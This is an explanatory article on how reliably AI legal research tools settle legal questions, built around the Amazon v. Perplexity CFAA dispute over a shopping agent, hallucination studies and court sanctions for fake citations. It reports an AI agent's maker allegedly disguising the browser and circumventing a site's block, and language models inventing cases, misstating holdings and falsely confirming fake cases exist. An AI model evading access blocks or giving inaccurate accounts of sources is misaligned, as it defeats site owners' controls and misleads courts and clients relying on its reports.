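# How reliably AI legal research tools settle questions of legal interpretation

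## Interpretive questions and what research can settle

AI legal research tools are programs, most of which run on large language models, that answer questions about the law from statutes, regulations and court decisions. Lawyers use them to prepare advice and court filings. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks such as shopping or booking for a person, can also use them to check whether a law covers what it is about to do. Whether the research helps depends on how often the tools get the law wrong. It also depends on whether the law has an answer yet, which better tools cannot change.

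An online shop tells the maker of a shopping agent, in writing, to keep the agent out. A user who has an account with the shop then lets the agent log in and asks it to buy something. If the agent logs in, does it access a computer "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal statute against hacking?

Perplexity AI, a startup, makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon's site. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was sending agents into customer accounts unannounced, had passed Comet off as Google Chrome, and had released a new version within 24 hours to get around a block. Amazon sued in November, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity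 AI, Inc* (2026), the court set out what a company must show when it sues under the part of the Act at issue. The company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond it, and thereby obtained information from a "protected computer" (in practice, nearly any machine on the internet). It must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Congress passed the Act in 1984 and did not define "access" or "authorization" in it.

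### The authorities

An authority is a statute, regulation or court decision that someone cites in support of a legal claim. The most important authorities here are the Act and four court decisions.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had used his valid login to search a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him whatever his motive. It described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether authorization depends only on technical barriers or also on contracts and policies.

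In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a firm that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The judges thought that opening pages anyone can see without a password was probably not access "without authorization". A customer account requires a password, so the decision gives little support for the shopping agent's access.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the same court, looks much closer. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered a person's social-media contacts on one page, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Under the decision, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users willingly shared their passwords, and access that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized.

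On a first reading, that settles the matter against the agent, and the trial judge in Amazon's case read the law in much the same way. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Such an order binds a party while the lawsuit continues, and to get one Amazon had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win. The judge found that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. In an earlier tentative ruling, she had indicated that it was a close call.

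On 4 August a panel of three appeals judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction. They decided the issue on the meaning of "accesses", without reaching "authorization". The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool. So the judges asked whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Only the browser on the user's own machine exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help. They also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping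 Perplexity. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that it was not enough for Amazon to prove that it had told Perplexity to stay away.

The ruling has held so far. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), arguing in part that the panel had wrongly failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact (MLex, 2026, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). When the panel ruled, Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* mentioned that Amazon could also petition the Supreme Court.

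The lawsuit, which is still undecided, went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint in September. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had cut some of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

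### Facts, interpretation and enforcement

An agent in this position can be unsure of three different things, and legal research helps with only one of them.

An agent can be unsure of the facts. The August ruling depends on which machine contacts Amazon's servers. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded there were no direct requests from Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that in September Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The two companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the identifying text that a browser sends to a website. If Amazon proves different facts, the same rule may produce the opposite result. An agent can't learn from case law how its own software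 routes a request, but its developers might be able to tell it.

Interpretive doubt is uncertainty about what a legal text or precedent means when applied to known facts. Suppose everyone agrees that screenshots go to Perplexity and instructions come back. They could still disagree about whether that is "access" by Perplexity, as the trial judge and the appeals judges did.

Doubt about enforcement concerns whether anyone will detect the conduct and act on it. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and Constantin notes that both the block and the new complaint against Perplexity rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The popup that Muse's users saw cited Amazon's Conditions of Use. The Ninth Circuit had written that its decision did not impair Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. So an agent can comply with the CFAA and still be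 blocked, or its maker can be sued for breach of contract.

People confuse how a statute is enforced with what it means. "No prosecutor has ever charged anyone for this" describes enforcement, and it is weak evidence of the statute's meaning.

### What binds a court

How much weight a decision carries depends first on which court made it. US federal courts have three main levels: district courts, which hold trials; courts of appeals, most of which cover a region or "circuit"; and the Supreme Court. An authority is controlling if the court deciding the question must follow it. A published Ninth Circuit decision controls every federal district court in its nine states, and later three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit must normally follow it too, until the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel overrules it. A judge in New York may find it persuasive but is free to disagree. District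 court decisions do not control any other judge. Perplexity relied on one, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a California judge declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively logged what users saw on Facebook. The appeals judges, who did not have to follow that decision, discussed it but called it an imperfect match.

Amazon also sued under California's computer-access statute, and the panel held that this claim failed along with the federal one. But California's courts have final authority over the meaning of California statutes, and they could read this one more broadly.

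The second thing to establish is what the court decided. A holding is a legal point the court decided, which later courts may have to follow. Much of what a judge writes is not part of the holding. *Power Ventures* is the best illustration, because both sides in the Amazon case argued about it. The judges in 2016 wrote at length about authorization, but they assumed that Power Ventures had "accessed" Facebook's computers, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out ten years later. An assumption that nobody argued over is not binding. A researcher who cites *Power Ventures* for the rule that an agent's maker accesses the site is therefore citing a real case for something it did not decide.

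In the August opinion, the judges ruled on a preliminary injunction, so they found only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access. They limited the holding to the record before them and expressly did not address whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry. They also thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose individual users to criminal liability on these facts. That remark is helpful for users, but it was a reason for the ruling on Perplexity, and no user was a party to the case.

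Third, the decision has to be good law, meaning that no court has overruled it and no legislature has repealed or superseded the text it rests on. The March injunction stopped being good law in August. *hiQ* is easier to get wrong because the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ twice, in 2019 and 2022, and only the second opinion is good law. The Supreme Court vacated the first in 2021 and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result. Sometimes a later decision undermines an earlier one without mentioning it.

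Finally, courts of equal rank can disagree. When two or more courts of appeals answer the same question differently, the result is called a split. Before *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit held that an employee who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose did not "exceed authorized access", while the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, held that such an employee did. The same search on a work computer could be a federal crime in Atlanta but not in San Francisco. Only the Supreme Court or Congress can end such a split nationwide, and it can last for years. No split exists yet on AI agents because the August opinion is the first appellate decision on the subject, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*.

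### Resolvable doubt and open questions

Research can resolve some interpretive doubts but not others. A doubt is resolvable if existing authority would remove it once the researcher found and understood that authority. A question is open if existing authority does not answer it or answers it in conflicting ways. Lawyers call a question that no court has yet faced a "question of first impression," and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) uses the phrase for what the August panel had to decide.

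The shopping agent's single question breaks up into several, and they do not all fall on the same side.

| Question under the CFAA | What the authorities provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In California, does a user's consent override the site's written refusal to a company that itself accesses the site? | *Power Ventures*: no | Resolvable |
| In California, is opening a public page without a password "without authorization"? | *hiQ*: probably not | Resolvable, though the ruling was preliminary |
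| In California, does the agent's maker "access" the site if only the user's browser contacts it? | Ninth Circuit, August 2026: probably not | Open until 4 August 2026, largely resolvable since |
| What if the maker controls the agent more closely, or contacts the site from its own servers? | The August panel declined to address greater control; the outcome of *Power Ventures* hints at liability | Open |
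| Does the *user* act without authorization by sending in an agent that the site has banned? | One favourable remark, no holding | Open |
| Does the agent's maker "access" the site, if the case arises in New York? | No controlling appellate decision on AI agents | Open |

Even when a legal question is open, research can find the competing arguments, show which answer similar cases support, and identify a principle, such as lenity, that favours one side. An agent that has done this research should be less uncertain than one that has not, but some doubt should remain because the answer depends on a court decision that has not been made yet.

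Settled and open questions look alike to the person or program doing the research. A search that finds nothing on point may mean either that no court has ruled or that the search missed the ruling. A researcher can treat an empty result as evidence that the question is open only if there are good grounds to trust the search.

### The steps of a research task

A research task has six steps. Language models often combine several of them, which makes it harder to see where an answer went wrong.

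1. **Recall.** The researcher starts from what it already knows of the statute and the leading cases. Memory can supply a fabricated authority, a case, quotation or statute that does not exist, which is how invented cases came to be in the filings in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).
2. **Search.** It looks for authorities it does not know or does not remember well. A search for "authorization" may bring up *Power Ventures* and miss the decision that turned on "access".
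3. **Reading.** It works out what each authority decided. The August opinion devotes long passages to Amazon's losing arguments, and a careless reader who takes one for the holding produces a misstated authority: a real source cited for something it does not say.
4. **Checking.** It confirms that each authority exists, supports the claim and is still good law. A check that stops at existence will pass the March injunction, which is real and easy to quote and has had no force since August.
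5. **Weighing.** It ranks the authorities by court and by how closely their facts match, and faces any conflict between them. Counting is the usual mistake, since a dozen articles about the March order do not outweigh one appellate opinion.
6. **Stating a conclusion with a confidence.** It says what the law probably is and how sure it is. A researcher can turn "unlikely to succeed on this record" into "legal", which damages calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove right, and leaves masked doubt: doubt that remains after research but no longer shows in the stated confidence.

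## Why language models invent cases and misstate holdings

Without a search tool, a language model answers legal questions from what it learned in training. If a user asks for a supporting case, the model may cite one that does not exist, complete with the parties' names, volume, page, court and year. The way models generate text largely explains these invented citations, and it helps explain why models also attach wrong holdings to real cases.

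### How a model writes a citation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has been trained on a huge body of text to estimate which token is likely to come next in any passage. To answer a question, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats.

American case citations have a very regular format, which models reproduce easily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The opinion starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993.

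Suppose a model has just written "As the Tenth Circuit held in". A case name almost has to follow, and the model produces one without looking anything up. If a suitable case appeared many times in the training text, the most likely continuation is its name, followed by the right volume and page. If no suitable case appeared, or one appeared only once or twice, the model still continues the sentence with likely tokens: a common surname, "v.", another surname, a number in the range of *Federal Reporter* volumes, and a year that fits the series. Each piece is plausible, but together they may not describe any real case.

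Some false citations are partly real. One that Liu and colleagues discuss reads *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993). The volume and page lead to a real opinion, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Randomness is not the main cause of these errors. A model's "temperature" setting controls how often it picks something other than its most likely output. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked most of their questions at a temperature of zero, where a model should always return its most likely answer, and they still got many false answers.

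There are theoretical reasons to expect these errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate of false output for models that predict text well, even if the training text contains no factual errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat the problem as one of classification, in which a model that can't distinguish false statements from true ones will produce some of the false ones. For example, nobody can work out from the facts of *Aves v. Shah* that the case starts on page 762, and page 726 looks just as plausible.

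Language models often guess when they have little information, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes declines to answer. The researchers propose changing how existing tests are scored.

### What the models of 2023 could recall

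Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts. They asked four models fourteen kinds of question about these decisions, running more than 800,000 queries in total. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

Nine of the fourteen tasks had answers that the researchers could look up, such as which court decided a case, who wrote the majority opinion, or what year the Supreme Court overruled it. On these, they counted wrong answers, but not refusals, as hallucinations. The other five, including stating a case's central holding, had no ready answer to compare with, so the researchers asked each question twice at a higher temperature and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. But a model that makes the same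 mistake twice passes this test, so the resulting hallucination rates are minimums.

Across the tasks with known answers, the hallucination rate ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 69% to 88% because it covers an early version of the study that did not include GPT-4. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) both give 58% to 82%. The study itself supports 88% as the upper figure. Dahl and colleagues reported it for Llama 2 in both a March 2024 draft and the published article. It is unclear why *Hallucination-Free?* gives 82%, since four of the people who wrote it also wrote the original study.

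Neither range is a rate of invented cases. Every question concerned a real case, and a wrong judge's name counted as much as a wrong holding. The rates for individual tasks are more informative. These are GPT-4's, for questions asked without any example answers:

| Question about a real case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
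| Who wrote the (majority) opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 40% | 49% | not asked |
| What is one authority it cites? | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

GPT-4 did no better than chance, which would be wrong half the time, when asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed. It did little better when asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, and was wrong 46% of the time. When asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 decisions, it was wrong 81% of the time.

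The first row slightly exaggerates the gap between courts. The citation in the question shows which series of reports a case comes from, and one series contains only Supreme Court decisions, so the citation alone identifies that court. The *Federal Reporter* covers 13 courts and the series for trial courts covers 94, so a guess is much less likely to be right for those cases. But when Dahl and colleagues pooled the results, error rates on other tasks were also higher for lower courts.

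Prominence also mattered within a single court. The researchers ranked Supreme Court cases by their position in the network of citations between cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply for cases above roughly the 90th percentile. *Hallucinating Law* suggests that this is because other courts and commentators cite and discuss famous cases more often, so the training text contains more about them. Magesh and colleagues make the same point with the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's school desegregation ruling. That year will appear many times in a model's training text, but the year of an obscure case may appear rarely or never, and the model will then give a realistic-looking year instead. When the models lacked the right answer, they also tended to give famous names. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, a celebrated nineteenth-century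 justice.

A court's prominence only partly explains how well the models did. Among the appeals courts, they did well on the Second and Ninth Circuits, as their prominence would suggest, but worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

Errors also varied with a case's age. The models made the fewest on Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 1969 and the most on the oldest and newest cases. For interpretive questions, errors on new cases are more serious than errors on old ones because the newest decision often controls. A model whose training text ended in the spring of 2026 might answer the shopping agent's question with an accurate citation to the March injunction, which has since been vacated.

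### False premises and misplaced confidence

Dahl and colleagues also asked questions based on false premises. Some asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented, and others asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information.

On Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false dissent 69% of the time and the false overruling 53% of the time. PaLM 2 accepted them 99% and 100% of the time. Llama 2 almost never did, but its good score reflects a different kind of error, because it often "rejected" the premise by denying that a real case or justice existed.

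A model also treats a question as text to continue, and a year naturally follows "In what year did the Court overrule this case?" *Hallucinating Law* attributes GPT-3.5's behaviour partly to training that rewards a model for following instructions. Dahl and colleagues argue that when a prompt contains a mistake, a model cannot stay faithful to both the prompt and the law.

These results come from 2023 models, and newer ones may do better, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the risk remains. It considers it plausible, though it has not measured this, that people without lawyers are especially exposed, because they describe their problems in terms of popular misconceptions that the model then builds on. An agent can make the same mistake on its own. If it asks "Since *Power Ventures* held that an agent's maker accesses the site, does the user's consent matter?", it assumes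 a point that the court in that case never decided.

It would help if models were less confident when they were wrong. To test whether they are, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten further answers to each question and measured a model's confidence as the share that agreed with its main answer. They then compared this confidence with how often the main answers were right. All four models were overconfident. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate but had a wider gap than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5. Its gap was 44 points on questions about who wrote a Supreme Court opinion.

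This measures the consistency of a model's answers, not the confidence it states. Consistency still matters because asking again is an obvious way to check an answer, and these models often repeated their mistakes. Asking whether a case was real was no better as a check, since they tended to say yes whether or not the case existed.

One result suggests that a model's readiness to answer strongly affects how often it invents material. When asked for a quotation from an appeals-court opinion, GPT-4 produced a false one 0.1% of the time. When the prompt first showed a few sample questions with answers, the rate was 64%, and for GPT-3.5 it went from zero to 100%. The most likely explanation is that the models had been declining to quote and the samples led them to try, although refusals were rare in the study as a whole.

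### Eight ChatGPT models on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models still invent cases by giving the same 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models released between late 2023 and late 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users at some point. The researchers took real court filings that contained false citations produced by AI and wrote prompts that could have generated them. One prompt asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman should have to pay court fees, lists her reasons and tells the model to cite relevant cases. The description of the experiment mentions no search tool, which suggests that the models produced their citations without looking up cases.

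Liu and colleagues checked all of the more than 8,000 case citations in the documents against CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case, or if the case at the cited volume and page had a different name. They did not count real cases cited for points the cases do not support, so they describe their rates as a lower bound.

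By this definition, about 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate dropped to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

These figures are not directly comparable to those from *Large Legal Fictions*, because the cases were chosen differently. GPT-3.5 got 69% of its answers wrong in that study and about 25% of its citations wrong in this one. Dahl and colleagues asked the models about randomly selected cases, including obscure ones. Here, the models drafted documents and chose which cases to cite. The GPT-3.5 models mostly chose landmark cases, and other decisions had cited the median case more than 500 times.

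The GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases of all eight models, with a median as low as 105 citations, and they had the lowest error rates. So citing less familiar cases can't fully explain why fabrication returned in later models.

Newer models also put more citations in each document. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's best rate, and about a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. Readers don't know in advance which citations are false, so they have to check them all.

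Checking a case also takes longer when it is obscure. A judge will recognise a landmark case and notice if a brief gets it wrong, but somebody has to find and read the opinion in a little-known one. Liu and colleagues point out that free databases are more likely to lack such cases, so a failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. If the person filing the document skips this work, the other side's lawyers, the court's clerks and the judge have to do it.

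*NitiBench+* (2026) had 33 models answer questions on Thai law from memory and checked every statute section they cited. The 13 proprietary models and two DeepSeek models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited. Some smaller models did far worse. Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of its cited sections. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, and a version with extra legal training still invented 11.1%.

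That is encouraging for the large models, but statutes are easier to cite than case law. A statute book has a limited list of numbered sections, so a wrong guess will often match a real one. Rates were much higher in two studies of academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references, and *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% to 95% of the citations from 13 models were invalid. None of these three tests measures the same thing as the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so they don't show whether models released in 2026 invent fewer American cases than GPT-5.1 did.

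Comparisons between tests are also unreliable because the rates depend on the database used to check citations. If a real case is missing from it, an automatic check may count the citation as invented. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by using Westlaw as well as a free source, and *NitiBench+* left out citations that its collection of statutes could not confirm or rule out. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) could not reliably distinguish any two of the systems it tested after allowing for sampling error, however complete the database was.

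### Real cases with the wrong holding

The 6.57% figure for GPT-5.1 covers only fabricated authority and mismatched names. Misstated authority can arise in much the same way. After a case name and the words "held that", the most likely continuation is the kind of sentence that usually appears near that name or topic, which might come from a losing argument or a commentator's summary. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may have seen far more text stating a general rule than text stating an exception, and may keep to the general rule even when given a document that states the exception.

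Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence of how often the 2023 models misstated holdings. They took 300 holdings stated by the models in Dahl's study, each for a different real case, and checked them by hand on Westlaw. The sample favoured answers that had passed the earlier contradiction test, and 115 had done so. Only 42 of the 300 were correct. The cases were chosen at random, so a model would presumably do better with cases it chose itself, but the result shows how much a test limited to fabricated citations can miss.

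For an interpretive question, misstated authority usually does more harm than fabricated authority. A researcher who looks up an invented case and finds nothing will doubt the claim again. But a misstated case exists, with the right name, court and year, and many people will stop checking there. To find the error, they would have to read the opinion and understand what the court decided. In a plausible-looking example that Liu and colleagues cite, a brief relied on *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real Pennsylvania decision, for a rule about what a plaintiff must show to prove defamation, but the opinion contains no such rule.

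*AI on Trial* similarly suggests that answers that describe the law correctly but cite a source that does not support them may be worse than outright invention, because they look authoritative and invite trust. Such an answer can at least be right by luck. A real case that makes an open question look settled is more dangerous for an agent. Before August 2026, a model that cited *Power Ventures* as deciding who "accesses" the site would have passed every check that the case existed and was still good law, and the agent would have treated the question as closed.

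An invented case can do as much damage as a misstated holding if nobody looks it up, since it can support any rule. But a simple search often exposes it, and an agent with access to a legal database can run that search for every citation. Confirming that a real case supports the claim takes more than a search, because it requires reading the opinion correctly, which the model may have failed to do the first time.

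## Court sanctions from Mata v. Avianca to 2026

Well over a thousand court rulings now deal with legal filings that contain AI-generated errors. In the most detailed of them, judges put lawyers under oath and asked how a false citation got into a brief and who had checked it. The lawyers' answers show how checks fail in practice, but they are much weaker evidence of how often AI research goes wrong.

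### The time limit in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to bring such a claim, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy "tolls" (pauses) the time limit. The argument was not absurd, because bankruptcy law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. Whether it was right depended on what the treaty and the bankruptcy statute mean, a question that research can sometimes settle.

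In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) described the research that followed. Schwartz had practised only in state courts, and his firm's database, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy tolls the limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on the country where the passenger sued, then stated, without citing any cases, that bankruptcy does toll the limit. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, for specific holdings in which courts had tolled the limit, and then for more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them.

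In all the prompts that Castel quoted, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for support and did not ask whether the argument was correct or whether any court had rejected it. ChatGPT would probably have produced similar cases even if every court in the country had rejected the argument, so Schwartz could learn almost nothing about the law from its answers.

Six of the decisions did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real appeals judges, but its docket number and its volume and page belonged to other cases. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes a claim by another man whom the airline had denied boarding. It also cites other decisions that do not exist. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

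Castel noted that the real cases in the filing, apart from one decision and part of another, did not support the points for which Schwartz had cited them. The argument would therefore have had almost no support even without the six invented cases.

Schwartz did make some checks. He found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. He could not find *Varghese*, but he told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access. *Varghese* had a *Federal Reporter* citation, however, and Schwartz knew that free websites would display a reported decision if he typed in its citation, so an empty result was strong evidence that the case was not real. A failed search on Fastcase alone would have proved little, because Fastcase was a poor source of federal cases.

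He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It said the case existed and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. It is unclear when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before submitting the cases to the court. In a later declaration, he said he asked only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Asking ChatGPT would have been a poor check at any point. Dahl and colleagues found that models of the time tended to say a case existed whether or not it did.

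Avianca's lawyers told the court in March that they could not find most of the cases. In April the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They did not admit what had happened until 25 May. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted it early. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the firm and Peter LoDuca, a colleague who had signed the filing without reading any of the cases. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

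The sanctions opinion concerns the lawyers' conduct. It does not decide whether bankruptcy stops the two-year clock.

### The duty to read

Castel relied mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, explained that a reasonable inquiry requires lawyers, at a minimum, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. The judges said they could think of no other way to ensure that an argument has a basis in law.

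The lawyer in that case, Jae Lee, had cited only two court decisions in her reply brief, and one of them did not exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* reprints her explanation. She wanted authority for applying the minimum wage to an injured worker who had no earnings records for the previous year. She thought the point was uncontroversial, but a long search turned up nothing, and ChatGPT then suggested the nonexistent case.

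The lawyer's search may have failed because the point was too obvious for anyone to litigate, because she missed the right case, or because she was wrong. The invented case didn't help determine which, but it made the question look settled in the brief. This is masked doubt, and it arose even though she had done some honest research first.

Rule 11 does not apply to an AI agent researching its own conduct, since the agent is not filing anything in court. But the reason for the duty still applies, because the agent has no good grounds for a conclusion based on a source it has not read.

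### Four checks that failed

**Running a brief through more AI tools.** Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company accused of trademark infringement. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in his June 2025 brief did not exist. He had also attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them.

Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review: vLex, a research service with AI features; Paxton AI, which he used as a citation checker; and AI once more. He suggested that these reviews had introduced the errors, but Failla found this explanation incoherent and did not believe it. She accepted only that AI had invented the cases. *Flycatcher* is therefore not evidence that three automated reviews failed to catch 14 fake cases, although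 people may cite it for that. Failla also ruled that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even on his own account, however many reviews he ran, because he had not read the cases.

His later filings also contained errors. When the court demanded an explanation, he attributed a quotation to *Mata* that was actually from a law firm's article about the case. He then filed a proposed reply brief citing a "Himmelstein" decision that did not exist. He had meant to cite a New York decision with a similar name, which both sides had already cited correctly in the same lawsuit. To defend himself, he sent the judge a screenshot of search results showing a real federal case with nearly the same name as the one he had cited. That case was about credit reporting and did not mention the New York statute in question, but a check of the name alone could easily have missed the error.

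Failla entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to another defendant's lawyer, who had exposed the false citations, according to National Law Review (2026). Feldman argued that this work had been unnecessary, but Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to point out each other's false citations.

Feldman also said that he sometimes confirmed an unreported case by looking for other cases that cited it. This is a reasonable extra check, but it is risky to rely on it instead of reading the case. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) describes a brief that cited *Berg v. Knox County*, supposedly a 2024 Sixth Circuit decision. The only source the court found on Westlaw that cited such a decision was the litigant's own briefing. A program that counted any search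 result as confirmation would have accepted that briefing as proof that the case existed.

In a Louisiana personal-injury case, a lawyer used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On 18 May he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

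It is unclear whether Claude added those seven quotations during the correction or left them in from the first draft. By then the lawyer had good evidence that the first draft was unreliable, because a person had checked some of it against the sources and found errors. He didn't have anyone check the second draft the same way.

**Relying on a specialist tool.** The clearest example of misstated authority is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial judge increased his sentencing level for his leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. The judges became suspicious when they saw that his main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Westlaw.

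Every authority the judges questioned existed, but three of the quotations were not real. The judges could not find similar wording in any relevant source, which made a simple mix-up unlikely. The brief also misstated two holdings. It said that in *United States v. Washington* the Sixth Circuit had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld it. It also said that the court in *United States v. Anthony* had vacated an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone. In fact, the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the court had ruled on how to count the people involved.

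The brief cited both cases by the correct name, volume and page, so a search would have found them. A reader who trusted the brief would have thought that both favoured Farris, but one went against him and the other concerned a different issue.

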